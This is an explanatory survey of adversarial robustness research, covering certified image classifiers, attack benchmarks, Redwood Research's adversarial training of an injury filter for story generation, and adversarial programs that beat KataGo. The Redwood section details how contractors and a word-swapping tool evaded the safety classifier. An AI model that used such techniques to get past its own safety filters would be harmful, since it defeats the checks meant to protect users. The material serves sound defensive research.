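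In practice nobody knows *p*A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies and use a lower limit cautious enough that the chance of issuing a false certificate is at most 0.1%. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the true rate of other labels could be as high as about 7 in 100,000, by the logic of the rule of three at a stricter confidence level. That caps the radius at 3.8σ, or 1.9 in this example. Sampling can support a guarantee against attackers here because the defender generates the noise, and even an attacker who chooses the picture can't change the noise distribution.

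Cohen and colleagues tried this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier labelled 57% of test pictures correctly. Its answer was correct and certified to a radius of 1 for 37% of pictures, and to a radius of 2 for 19%. Less noise improved ordinary accuracy but reduced the radii. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute.

### What a radius of 1.16 leaves out

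A radius of 1.16 is small for a picture of this size. An attacker limited to that distance could change 1,000 of the 150,528 numbers by 9 steps each on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, or all of them by less than one step. Brightening the whole picture by 1% of the full range moves it a distance of 3.9, more than three times the certified radius, though few people would notice. Turning the camera a few degrees, adding snow or putting the ox on a beach usually changes the numbers far more. The classifier may well handle these pictures correctly, but the certificate doesn't cover them.

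Other proofs cover different ranges of changes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes smoothing with different types of noise to certify regions of other shapes. *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) cites certificates for geometric changes and for patches, which are small areas that an attacker may change without limit. In each case, researchers first had to define the range mathematically, which is feasible for rotations of up to ten degrees but much harder for images of the same ox in any weather.

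A certificate also covers only small changes to the picture it was computed for. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that nobody can list all the pictures around which a classifier should be stable, since many of them don't exist yet. An owner with enough time could certify each new picture as it arrives. That would show that small changes can't alter the label, but the label could still be wrong. For example, a classifier that mistakes a wolf for a dog can have a valid certificate for "dog". The 37% figure comes from 500 test pictures whose correct labels Cohen and colleagues knew. For other photographs it is a statistical estimate, which holds only if they come from the same source as the test pictures.

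Cohen and colleagues describe a further gap in their guarantee. Their system gives no answer when the vote is close. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can't make a different label win, but can push the vote close enough to a tie that the system often gives no answer. This hardly matters for a photo album, but a self-driving car still has to act when it gets no answer about the object ahead.

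### Kinds of change absent from training

Researchers have to test classifiers against changes that a proof doesn't cover. One common test, ImageNet-C, applies 19 kinds of distortion to photographs at five levels of severity. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) groups them into noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Nobody picks the distortions to defeat a particular classifier, and *TESTNAV* (2026) notes that the benchmark applies them one at a time. A classifier could therefore pass the test with foggy photographs and blurred ones, but fail on a photograph that is both.

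In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test with deliberate attacks. They attacked 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers in nine ways, each at 20 strengths. Besides the usual norm-ball attacks, they shifted pixels slightly, changed colours, applied elastic distortions, and altered images through JPEG compression. None of the classifiers had been trained against all of these attacks.

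Some attacks are so strong that no classifier could do well against them, and plain accuracy would make every defence look bad. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore divided each classifier's accuracy under an attack by that of a small network trained against the same attack. They call this percentage the competitiveness ratio. The best defence averaged 67.76% over all 180 combinations of attack and strength. The best score was only 3.30% when each classifier was judged on its own worst combination.

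That score means 3.30% of the specialist network's accuracy. Since the specialist network's accuracy is below 100%, the actual accuracy was below 3.30%, although the score is often quoted as an accuracy of 3.30%, including in the 2024 paper on resilience. By this measure, all 16 defences did worse than a program that answers "cat" to every picture in CIFAR-10, which would be right 10% of the time under any attack.

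Improving a defence's average performance did not always improve its worst-case performance. In one set of experiments, longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average score and left the worst-case score about the same.

Attacks that move pixels around, including the elastic ones, were generally the hardest to withstand, so a developer can now expect trouble from them. But researchers learned this by trying the attacks, and a developer can't use it to predict how the classifier will respond to the next kind. The attacks in a benchmark for unforeseen attacks also become easier to foresee as the benchmark ages. In December 2025 MultiRobustBench still used the same nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, all of which developers of new defences could look up.

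### Updating a defence after release

Dai, Xiang and colleagues conclude that no single classifier is likely to withstand every present and future kind of attack. They propose that developers also aim for resilience, the ability to recover from a new attack. Under their definition, a resilient defence stays accurate on ordinary pictures and known attacks. It also has some resistance to a new attack, and though it may make more errors at first, within a set time it performs as well against the new attack as against the old ones.

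Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested an easier version of the problem, in which someone tells the defender how each new attack works. They first trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against ℓ2 attacks. They then introduced three more attacks, one at a time, and briefly retrained the classifier after each: one that shifts pixels, one limited by the ℓ∞ norm and one that changes colours. The table gives the classifier's accuracy when each round of retraining used only the newest attack. In the last column, the attacker may use whichever of the four attacks works on each picture.

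| Latest training | ℓ2 attack | Shifted pixels | ℓ∞ attack | Changed colours | Worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 attack | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| Shifted pixels | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| ℓ∞ attack | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
| Changed colours | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |

The update against shifted pixels worked, but the next two updates almost completely undid it. After all three, an attacker who could choose among four published attacks would still have succeeded on nearly every picture. A developer who tested each update against only the newest attack would have seen every update succeed.

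It helped a great deal to keep training on the old attacks and to add a penalty on how far an attack could move the classifier's internal scores for each label. With both changes, the classifier ended at 35% under the worst of the four attacks. Training on the most damaging known attack for each picture did about as well without the penalty (36%), but the last update took 8.5 hours instead of 3.4.

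The penalty also gave some protection against kinds of attack absent from training. After training on ℓ2 attacks alone, accuracy under shifted pixels was 48% with a strong penalty and 2% without it. This is evidence that new kinds of attack are not completely unpredictable, because a classifier whose scores change little under one attack tends to be steadier under others. But in a wider test, classifiers trained against only one of 12 kinds of attack, with various penalties, kept at most 8.36% accuracy when the attacker could choose among all 12, again below the score of the program that always answers "cat".

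Resilience suits systems whose owners can notice an attack and tolerate some losses while they repair the damage. A website that filters uploaded pictures is probably one such system. Resilience offers less to the first person harmed by a new attack, and nothing against an attack that nobody detects. A developer who adopts it stops claiming that the classifier withstands every change and claims instead that known failures get fixed quickly, which others can check.

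### When adversarial examples are unavoidable

The long run of broken defences led Shafahi and colleagues to ask whether any classifier could avoid adversarial examples. They proved that for some collections of pictures, none can. Their theorem treats a picture as a point in a cube with one dimension for each of its *n* numbers. It makes two main assumptions:

- The pictures in a class are not packed too tightly into any part of the cube. The number *U* is the highest density the class reaches, where 1 means that the pictures are spread evenly over the whole cube.
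- The classifier assigns a label to every point in the cube, and gives the class in question no more than half of the volume.

Take a random picture from the class. Then the probability that the classifier gets it wrong, or that an adversarial example lies within ℓ2 distance ε of it, is at least

1 − *U* × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

In a cube with thousands of dimensions, if a region fills at least half the volume, nearly all the remaining points lie close to it. The pictures that the classifier doesn't label "ox" fill at least half the cube, so almost every picture it does label "ox" is close to one of them. This holds whatever the shape of the boundary, so no training method can change it. For an evenly spread class (*U* = 1) and a distance of 1, the formula gives 99.97%. That distance is very short compared with the diagonal of CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional cube, which is about 55.

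Pictures spread evenly over the cube look like television static. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar colours, which confines photographs to a tiny part of the cube and makes *U* enormous. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that knowing the other pixels narrows each number to half its range. For CIFAR-10, *U* would then be 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18. That is a third of the cube's diagonal and far larger than the 0.5 that researchers usually allow in ℓ2 tests on this dataset. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is even weaker for the ℓ∞ norm.

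Shafahi and colleagues don't claim to know *U* for photographs, and they say that nobody can know the exact distribution of real-world images. If photographs lie on a thin surface inside the cube, *U* is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee. They answer that adding a little noise to each picture could thicken the surface, and the argument would then apply to the noisy pictures.

Their experiments suggest that how densely the pictures cluster matters more than the number of pixels. They enlarged handwritten MNIST digits to 3,136 pixels, which gave them about as many dimensions as CIFAR-10 pictures. Digits are simple and much alike, so they cluster densely, and the theorem leaves more room for a robust classifier. Classifiers for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool than those for the enlarged digits, with or without adversarial training. This fits the theory, but it can't show how much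 of the difference might be removed by better training.

The theorem's second assumption does not hold for a classifier that may answer "don't know", although an attacker can then alter pictures to make it give that answer, as with randomised smoothing. Even if adversarial examples exist, finding them might take too much computation.

The theorem applies to every possible way of labelling pictures, including a person's, which limits what it can imply about small changes to photographs. If people label photographs correctly and keep the same label throughout a small norm ball, as Goodfellow and Papernot say they do, then adversarial examples can't be inevitable at that distance. Certificates also limit what the theorem can imply. Cohen and colleagues' classifier was right and certified to a radius of 1 on 37% of its ImageNet test pictures, so the geometry can make failure unavoidable at that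 distance for at most about 63% of such pictures.

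## A story filter meant never to miss an injury

A certificate for an image classifier depends on a formula for the changes it covers. Many harms have no formula, and people recognise them only by looking or reading. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, tried to bring the failure rate close to zero for one such harm, injury in stories. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting program, which continues stories and is meant never to let anyone in them get hurt. The injuries stood in for catastrophes that a future AI system might cause. The team chose them because ordinary readers can spot an injury and small language models can do the task acceptably well.

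### Why a good average was not enough

Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who proposed the project and sat on Redwood's board, explains in *low stakes alignment* that average performance is enough in low-stakes situations, where no small number of decisions matters much. Developers can let the system make mistakes and retrain it on them. In a high-stakes situation, a single decision can do damage that retraining can't repair, so the system has to get it right the first time.

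In 2018 Christiano described three routes to good worst-case performance. One is adversarial training, in which developers search for failures and train the model on them, but some failures will probably remain however hard they search. In Christiano's example, finding the *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The twentieth would then take 12 days and the thirtieth 34 years, so testers would stop long before they ran out of failures.

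Developers could make the search easier by letting the adversary describe a dangerous input without constructing it. Redwood's example is a model that misbehaves when it sees a valid record of Bitcoin transactions long enough to show that the year is 2030. Nobody can produce that record today, even if they know the model would fail on it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives Christiano's two conditions for these descriptions, which are called "pseudo-inputs". It must still be easy enough for the model to avoid bad behaviour on all of them, and the adversary must be able to find a bad one easily if any exist.

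Another route is to prove that no input causes a catastrophe, which requires a formal definition of "catastrophe". The last route is transparency, where developers look inside the model to find conditions that would make it fail, then train it on examples of those conditions. Christiano warned that many rounds of this might leave only failures that people can't understand.

Christiano did not expect any of these methods to eliminate ordinary mistakes. He hoped to rule out "malign" failures, in which a system competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. The story filter's failures were ordinary mistakes, in which a small model misread a sentence. Christiano accepted that this weakened the comparison with dangerous AI, but thought it made the project perhaps half as useful, not a hundredth. A missed injury still counts against a claim of adversarial robustness, whatever its cause, because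 the filter was meant never to miss one.

Engineers measure reliability in "nines", so 99.9% is three nines. Christiano had in mind at least ten nines, which means no more than one failure in ten billion.

### The generator and the filter

The system adds one sentence to a story in four steps:

1. A user supplies three sentences.
2. A generator, which is a language model trained on fan fiction, proposes a fourth.
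3. A smaller language model, the classifier, estimates the probability that the new sentence introduces an injury.
4. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and the generator tries again, up to 100 times.

The team's basic rule counted anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut as an injury, including illness and death. Contractors needed much more guidance. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, their instructions ran to eight pages and specified that injuries to vampires counted but injuries to zombies did not.

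A filter that rejects everything never misses an injury, so Ziegler and colleagues also measured story quality. They asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered sentences, and made the threshold as strict as they could without a noticeable loss of quality. The resulting system discards any sentence with an estimated chance of injury above about 0.2%. It rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but people still preferred the filtered version about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss.

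This strictness does little harm because a story can continue in many equally good ways, but the filter sometimes distorts the story. In an Astral Codex Ten test, the only continuation of a nuclear bomb scene to pass the filter was a note from the "author" about writing fan fiction for the first time. In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler says he expects such a strict filter to do more damage on tasks with fewer acceptable answers.

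### Three rounds of attack

The team trained a classifier on ordinary labelled stories, then attacked it in three ways. After each round of attacks, they retrained it on all the examples collected so far.

In the first round, contractors wrote their own stories and watched the classifier's score as they typed. They could submit a story if it scored below 5% and they thought it contained an injury. The round added 1,492 training examples. Other contractors labelled these and judged only 46% to be injurious.

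In the second round, GPT-3 paraphrased the successful stories, changing names and details. The team kept the versions that the classifier accepted and had people check them, because checking a story is much quicker than inventing one. This added 12,514 examples, of which 21% were injurious.

For the last round, the team built a rewriting tool that gave contractors an injurious passage and highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. Clicking on a word listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. In one session that Ziegler and colleagues recorded, the passage began with a rescuer who expected to search through more than a hundred bodies, and the classifier's estimated chance of injury was 67%. Swapping words and adding a clause about smuggling lowered the estimate to 0.2% in 23 minutes. This round added 4,904 examples, 62% of them injurious.

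### Two misses among 2,447 injuries

To test the classifier on ordinary stories, the team collected 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The final classifier missed two of these. In one, a character tells another that he "didn't look so good" when they last met, which might mean he was injured or drunk. The other mentions somebody's "past life", which implies a death.

Missing two of 2,447 injuries is a rate of 0.08%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 0.01% to 0.30%. The classifier from before the adversarial training also missed two. A test of this size would probably not have shown an improvement even if the three rounds of training had halved the miss rate.

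Users see only the sentences that pass the filter. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that 2.2 in 100,000 of these contain an injury, compared with about 2,400 in 100,000 without a filter. This is roughly a thousandfold improvement, but the first classifier had already reached 3.0 in 100,000 with the same kind of strict threshold. The final rate is between four and five nines of reliability, or about 2,200 injuries in a hundred million uses. By the rule of three, confirming ten nines by random sampling would take about 30 billion sentences without a failure.

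The failure rate also depends on the story. Suppose that 19 out of 20 continuations of a fight scene contain an injury, and that the filter misses 0.08% of injuries and accepts every harmless sentence. The generator will usually propose many injuries before it produces something harmless, and the filter could miss any of them, so about 1.5% of the sentences that pass would contain an injury. The team's estimate of 2.2 in 100,000 allows for this effect, but it is an average across ordinary stories. Someone who wanted an injury could raise the odds several hundredfold just by asking for fight scenes, without knowing anything about the classifier.

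Errors in the labels make such low rates harder to measure. Two people labelled each test passage, and a third settled the 391 cases where they disagreed. But if both labellers overlooked an injury, the passage counted as harmless and any miss by the classifier went unrecorded. The test may also have covered a narrow range of injuries, as Ziegler accepts in the interview with Filan. The team had trained the generator on stories in alphabetical order and stopped early, so it wrote mostly about Alex Rider, a teenage spy.

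### Harder to attack but no safer on ordinary stories

Adversarial training had a clearer effect on deliberate attacks. The table gives the average time contractors needed to find a failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

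The final classifier also rejected most of the examples that contractors had made to defeat earlier versions. Examples that defeated the final classifier usually defeated the earlier ones too, which suggests that training had removed some old weaknesses without creating many new ones. Redwood kept the old examples at every stage, whereas the image classifier that lost its protection against shifted pixels was retrained only on the newest attack.

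Redwood initially presented these results as progress. The team later published a more critical account and said they regretted giving a misleading impression of how much they had achieved. They had wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, but random sampling still turned up failures, and adversarial training had not made them less frequent. The sampling found two misses before the training and two after, which is too few to show on its own that the failure rate hadn't fallen. But Ziegler and colleagues had also compared the classifiers at looser thresholds, where all of them missed more injuries, and again found no clear difference.

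Serious failures also remained. A researcher spent about an hour using the tool to write a passage in which a man's "heart exploded, and he died instantly", followed by some advice about camouflaged ships, and the classifier accepted it. Astral Codex Ten describes several similar examples that open with a gentle romantic scene, mention extreme violence in a few words and then switch to another kind of writing. Developers could train against this recognisable pattern, but another example, in which a man sat in his fireplace and "let the flames lap at his flesh", doesn't fit it.

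A classifier can become harder to attack without becoming safer on ordinary inputs if the two kinds of failure have little in common. Passages made with the tool tend to contain odd words, and a classifier can learn to flag odd words without getting better at recognizing injuries. Attackers then have to spend longer finding words it doesn't flag. An ordinary story that only hints at a death contains no such odd words, so the classifier still misses it.

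The team suspected that this accounted for much of their gain, and a follow-up experiment supports that. They tested the final classifier on tool-made examples kept out of training, most of which were injurious. It rated more than 99% of them as less than 50% likely to contain an injury. It still rejected most of the injurious ones, but only because the threshold was so strict. Training had slightly raised its scores for these passages without teaching it to recognise the injuries in them.

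The team's own choices might explain the result, so they did not conclude that adversarial training cannot work. The classifier was small. They updated it only once during the last round, so contractors could use the same few tricks repeatedly. They had also told contractors to get the lowest score they could while keeping an injury in the text, which rewarded vague hints over obvious violence.

### Failure rates on attacks and time to failure

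Very low failure rates are hard to measure, so Ziegler and colleagues proposed two substitutes: the failure rate on a set of adversarial examples, and the time it takes to find a new one.

The failure rate on adversarial examples is useful only for comparing classifiers. Every example in Redwood's sets had fooled the classifier it was made to attack, so that classifier's failure rate was 100% by construction. A later classifier's lower rate shows that it resists those particular examples. The set stays fixed once it is made, so a developer who trains on similar examples can expect to do well on it.

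Time to failure measures how long an attacker takes to defeat the current classifier while adapting to its responses. Redwood assigned contractors to classifiers at random and didn't tell them which one they faced, so the result is good evidence that the final classifier was about twice as hard for these people to defeat with these tools. It is much weaker evidence about safety. If successes come at a steady rate, an attacker with the tool and one hour would succeed 99% of the time against the first classifier and 90% of the time against the last. Twelve more doublings would raise the average time to most of a working year, but nobody knows whether later doublings would take as little effort as the first.

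The measure also depends on the attackers. Surge AI, which supplied many of the contractors, chose patient people with creative-writing experience and some understanding of AI. But Ziegler told Filan that the contractors relied on a handful of strategies and that others almost certainly existed. Redwood's researchers used different methods and found more serious failures. The 26-minute average therefore doesn't show that the worst failures take longer to find, or that a different attacker would need as long.

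The time needed to find an adversarial example also depends on what counts as one. Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial examples, compared with 0.4% of ordinary passages. Because of a misunderstanding with a supplier, they could not answer "unsure" in the final tests, and many borderline passages were labelled as injuries. One researcher rated ten examples against each classifier and found those against the later versions somewhat less serious. Adversarial training may therefore have helped more than the times indicate, though forty ratings by one person are weak evidence.

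The threat model also gave attackers more freedom than ordinary users have. Contractors could write the final sentence themselves, while a real user writes only the opening and has to wait for the generator to produce an injury that the filter misses. The generator would rarely write about an exploding heart and camouflaged ships. Redwood allowed this because it wanted a filter that would hold even if the generator were trying to evade it. The measured times probably understate how long an attack would take on an ordinary story-writing website.

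Despite these limits, deliberately searching for failures was much cheaper than random sampling. The team estimated that finding one failure of the first classifier by random sampling would require labelling about 30,000 passages and cost $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. Most of that saving came from the deliberate search, since the tool only made contractors about twice as fast.

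### Whether later work has come closer

Larger models can catch some of the failures that Redwood found. One reader gave GPT-3 a version of the exploding-heart passage, and it recognised the death when told to work through the text step by step. The team replied that this was unsurprising, because they had built the passage to fool a different model. To compare the two models' robustness, someone would have to attack GPT-3 with the same tools and see how long it took to fool it.

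Redwood planned to continue with simpler tasks. Astral Codex Ten mentions one, checking whether the brackets in a line of text match. A program can instantly label any number of such examples, which allows many more rounds of attack and retraining. But bracket matching has a formal definition, unlike the harm the original project aimed to prevent. Redwood later turned to other research.

Two years later, Casper, Schulze and colleagues reported in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) that adversarial training still struggles to fix failures unlike the attacks used in training. Their alternative disturbs the signals inside a model during training, so developers don't need to find an input that causes each failure. This resembles the suggestion in Christiano's 2018 essay to let the adversary control part of the model's internal computation. The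 method may protect against a wider range of attacks, but it cannot by itself show that no failures remain.

Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) note in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that red teams had found critical weaknesses in leading models trained to refuse harmful requests, so these models were far from being systems in which nobody can find a failure. Wang and colleagues also want testers to prioritize clear product safety specifications over abstract ethical principles. Redwood's experience supports them, since its labellers disagreed on one adversarial example in ten even with eight pages on what counts as an injury.

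## Go programs that lose to new versions of a patched attack

The rules of the board game Go settle who has lost, whereas Redwood's labellers often disagreed about what counted as an injury. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) give other reasons why the game should favour the defender. On each turn an opponent can only place one stone or pass, which leaves at most 362 choices on the standard 19-by-19 board. The best programs play far better than any human. Go is also already a contest, so a program doesn't have to give up ordinary skill to resist attack.

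Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is out of reach in Go, it will probably be harder to achieve in messier applications. That is plausible, but Go also has features that help the attacker. A game lasts hundreds of moves and the board has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can test them all. A Go program has to move on every turn and can't refuse a suspicious position or ask a person for help. No program plays perfectly, so every program has some weakness, and its robustness depends on how hard that weakness is to find and use.

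### A weak player that beats the strongest program

Players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing millions of games against itself (self-play). Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo also searches possible continuations, and the number of "visits" is roughly the number of positions it examines. More visits make it stronger but slower. The networks from late 2023 needed only 64 visits per move to play better than the best humans.

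In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat KataGo. Under their threat model, the adversary could show KataGo's network any position and see its output, but had no access to the network's parameters. KataGo stayed fixed while the adversary learned only from its games against KataGo. When searching for a move, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

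The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It beat KataGo in 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The rule stopped the attack and barely affected KataGo's strength.

Training an adversary against the patched program produced a different attack. The adversary sets up a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a chain that loops back on itself, known as a cyclic group. While KataGo treats this chain as safe, the adversary surrounds it from the outside and captures all of it. KataGo could usually save the chain by capturing the stones inside the loop first, but it detects the danger too late.

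This adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and 72% at ten million. Yet it plays Go badly, and amateurs can beat it. KataGo beats professionals but loses to an adversary they would easily beat, so its results against strong players are a poor guide to its worst-case performance.

Human experts learned the method and used it without computer help to beat several top programs. KataGo's developer, David Wu, writing as lightvector in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, recalls that the misjudgement of cyclic groups first came to light in about 2020 or 2021, and that every other Go program he tested then shared it. Wang and colleagues later showed that an opponent could bring about positions with such groups in almost every game.

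### Training on the known attack

In December 2022 Wu began patching the weakness through adversarial training. KataGo started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players online found more examples. The patched program stopped losing to the original adversary.

Tseng and colleagues then resumed training the adversary against the patched program, and the adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. Its strategy changed only slightly, and the training used 8% of the compute used for the defence. KataGo lost less often when it searched more. A cyclic adversary beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

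Another adversary found a "gift" attack, which doesn't involve loops. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, then can't recapture one because doing so would repeat an earlier board position, which the superko rule forbids. The adversary uses the spare turn to rescue a group that should have been lost. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits.

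In a comment on *Beyond the board*, the team's summary of its work, Wu writes that the network has probably learned that this arrangement of stones is safe and missed the rare exception. The arrangement is common in ordinary games, where the order of moves usually makes it harmless. The superko rule almost never affects the result, and in these positions the network's predictions stay the same when Wu changes the rule. The mistake lies only two or three moves ahead, so extra search usually catches it.

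In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. The new version still had a weakness that tests against these two adversaries did not reveal. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which builds larger loops, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. That is 1,024 times as much search as this network needs to play above human level.

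Tseng and colleagues started from an old attack, so the new one took little extra compute. The extra training took 293 days of work by a V100, a chip used for training neural networks. That is about 0.7% of the 41,511 V100-days that had gone into the program the attack beat. The share is 9% if it includes training the earlier adversaries that the new attack was built from. The new attack's win rate was still rising when they stopped training it.

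### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's patches each responded to attacks that somebody else had found. Tseng and colleagues tried to anticipate attacks by alternating attack and defence, a method they call iterated adversarial training. They started from the 2022 version of KataGo. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until it stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. The final program was slightly weaker than the original but still far above human level.

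KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each adversary at 256 visits, but it rarely reached 100%, even against opponents that play poor Go. It kept beating earlier adversaries, and all the old games stayed in its training data, as Redwood's old examples did.

Some rounds made the defence look stronger than it was. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did badly against KataGo at 16 visits or more, and a team that stopped after round eight might have reported that the program was nearly secure. The adversary from round nine then beat every earlier version of KataGo, even at 4,096 visits, including the three that had held up. Tseng and colleagues think that the weaker adversaries had got stuck during training, and that those three versions were no more robust than the last one.

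A fresh adversary trained against the final program won 81% of games at 512 visits. It started from an early version of the original attacker, played no games against the versions from rounds one to eight, and used less than 5% of the compute that had gone into the program. Its attack again used a loop, but one held together by "bamboo joints", a shape that normally connects stones securely. The adversary threatens to split one of the joints, KataGo protects it, and that move fills the last point that was keeping the whole loop alive.

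The table lists the win rates for the main attacks. The compute figures include the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the attacker started from. A dash means that Tseng and colleagues give no figure.

| Program | Attack | Attacker's compute as a share of the program's | Attacker's wins at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | 10% | – | 97% | – |
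| KataGo, December 2023 | Further-trained cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger loops | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from round nine | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh adversary (bamboo joints) | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary that opens by passing | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

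Patching a known attack took much less compute than finding the next one. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 chip-days and training the adversaries took 5,114. A developer who defends a program this way has to do both. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, so that a program could train against many more of them. They also suggest training against a population of different opponents, or updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

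### Changing the type of network

Wu had suggested that the cause might be KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe and fail to extend it to large loops. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program played at the level of a top professional with heavy search, and it won two of three games against professionals.

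The transformer had the same weakness. The original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The weakness appeared early in the transformer's training and did not seem to shrink as the transformer got stronger.

The transformer lost only one game to a professional, who chose the "Flying Dagger", a notoriously difficult opening that early versions of KataGo also misplayed. Wu had fixed this in KataGo by adding positions from the opening to its training. The transformer trained without those positions and developed a similar weakness, which suggests that self-play tends to leave the same gaps each time.

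Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the cyclic weakness, since a program that only faces itself may rarely meet positions that it misjudges. But in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained two 19-by-19 Go networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and their convolutional network still lost about 70% of its games to the original cyclic adversary. Cyclic groups may be too rare in any ordinary collection of games for a network to learn to judge them.

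Ju and colleagues' second network, which mixes convolutional and transformer layers, lost only 24% of its test games. This is an improvement, and the design might make cyclic groups easier to learn. But the 720 test games started from just 24 openings, each with a loop already on the board, and the opponent was the adversary from 2022. KataGo's first patch had already stopped that adversary completely, and newly trained adversaries then beat the patched version. Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network.

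Wu and volunteers have kept improving KataGo. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, fixes for blind spots continued through 2025. KataGo added stronger networks in March and April 2026 and released networks based on transformers later that year. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says in its notice *Transformers are here* that the transformer networks make "fewer misreads in complicated fights". That may include fights over loops, but the notice reports no games against an adversary trained to beat the new networks.

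### One weakness to people, many to the program

A person who understands one cyclic attack can defend against nearly all of them. Tseng and colleagues found that the variations from their nine rounds did not change how hard the attacks were for humans to handle. The loops changed in size and position, and so did the stones inside them, but the advice to a beginner was still to capture the inside group before losing the loop.

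The human category does match something real in the program's behaviour, since in one experiment the loop itself caused a misjudgement. Tseng and colleagues built a position on an 11-by-11 board in which black was winning, but the transformer gave white an 80% chance. When they changed one stone so that the loop no longer closed, the estimate for white fell to 2%, which was right.

Training on some loops still did little to correct KataGo's judgement of others. Wu lists some of the ways loops can differ: the size of the loop, whether it encloses an empty space of its own, whether the stones inside are safe, how many free points each group has, and whether there is another loop inside. Even ten yes-or-no features would give 1,024 combinations. Such positions are too rare for KataGo to learn them all, and what it learns from ordinary groups doesn't carry over well. Wu thinks an adversary finds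 one or two of the many flaws more or less by chance, and once it is winning, it doesn't need to find the others.

This is a problem for anyone who tries to make a system safe by listing its failure modes. A Go expert would list "misjudges cyclic groups" as one entry, and might have marked it as fixed after the first patch. But that entry covered many cases that were separate for the program, and the patch fixed only some of them. A developer can't tell from the human description how far a fix extends. The only way to find out is to test on new cases of the same kind, preferably chosen by someone trying to get around the fix.

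The rule against early passing worked better because it did not depend on what the network had learned. Wang and colleagues could define the dangerous passes exactly, and the rule excluded all of them. A similar rule for cyclic groups would be harder to write, because some of them are safe and the program has to evaluate each one.

Some protection did carry over between variations. The fresh adversary with the bamboo joints won only 4% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 256 visits, although that version had not trained against it. The cyclic adversary made for the December 2023 version won only 5% against the program from the nine rounds. Both adversaries had trained against a different target, so these results show that a defended program can resist attacks developed against other programs. That matters if attackers are lazy or can't get access to the program they want to beat.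 The protection still has gaps, since the adversary from round nine, also trained against a different program, beat the December 2023 version in 66% of games at 256 visits.

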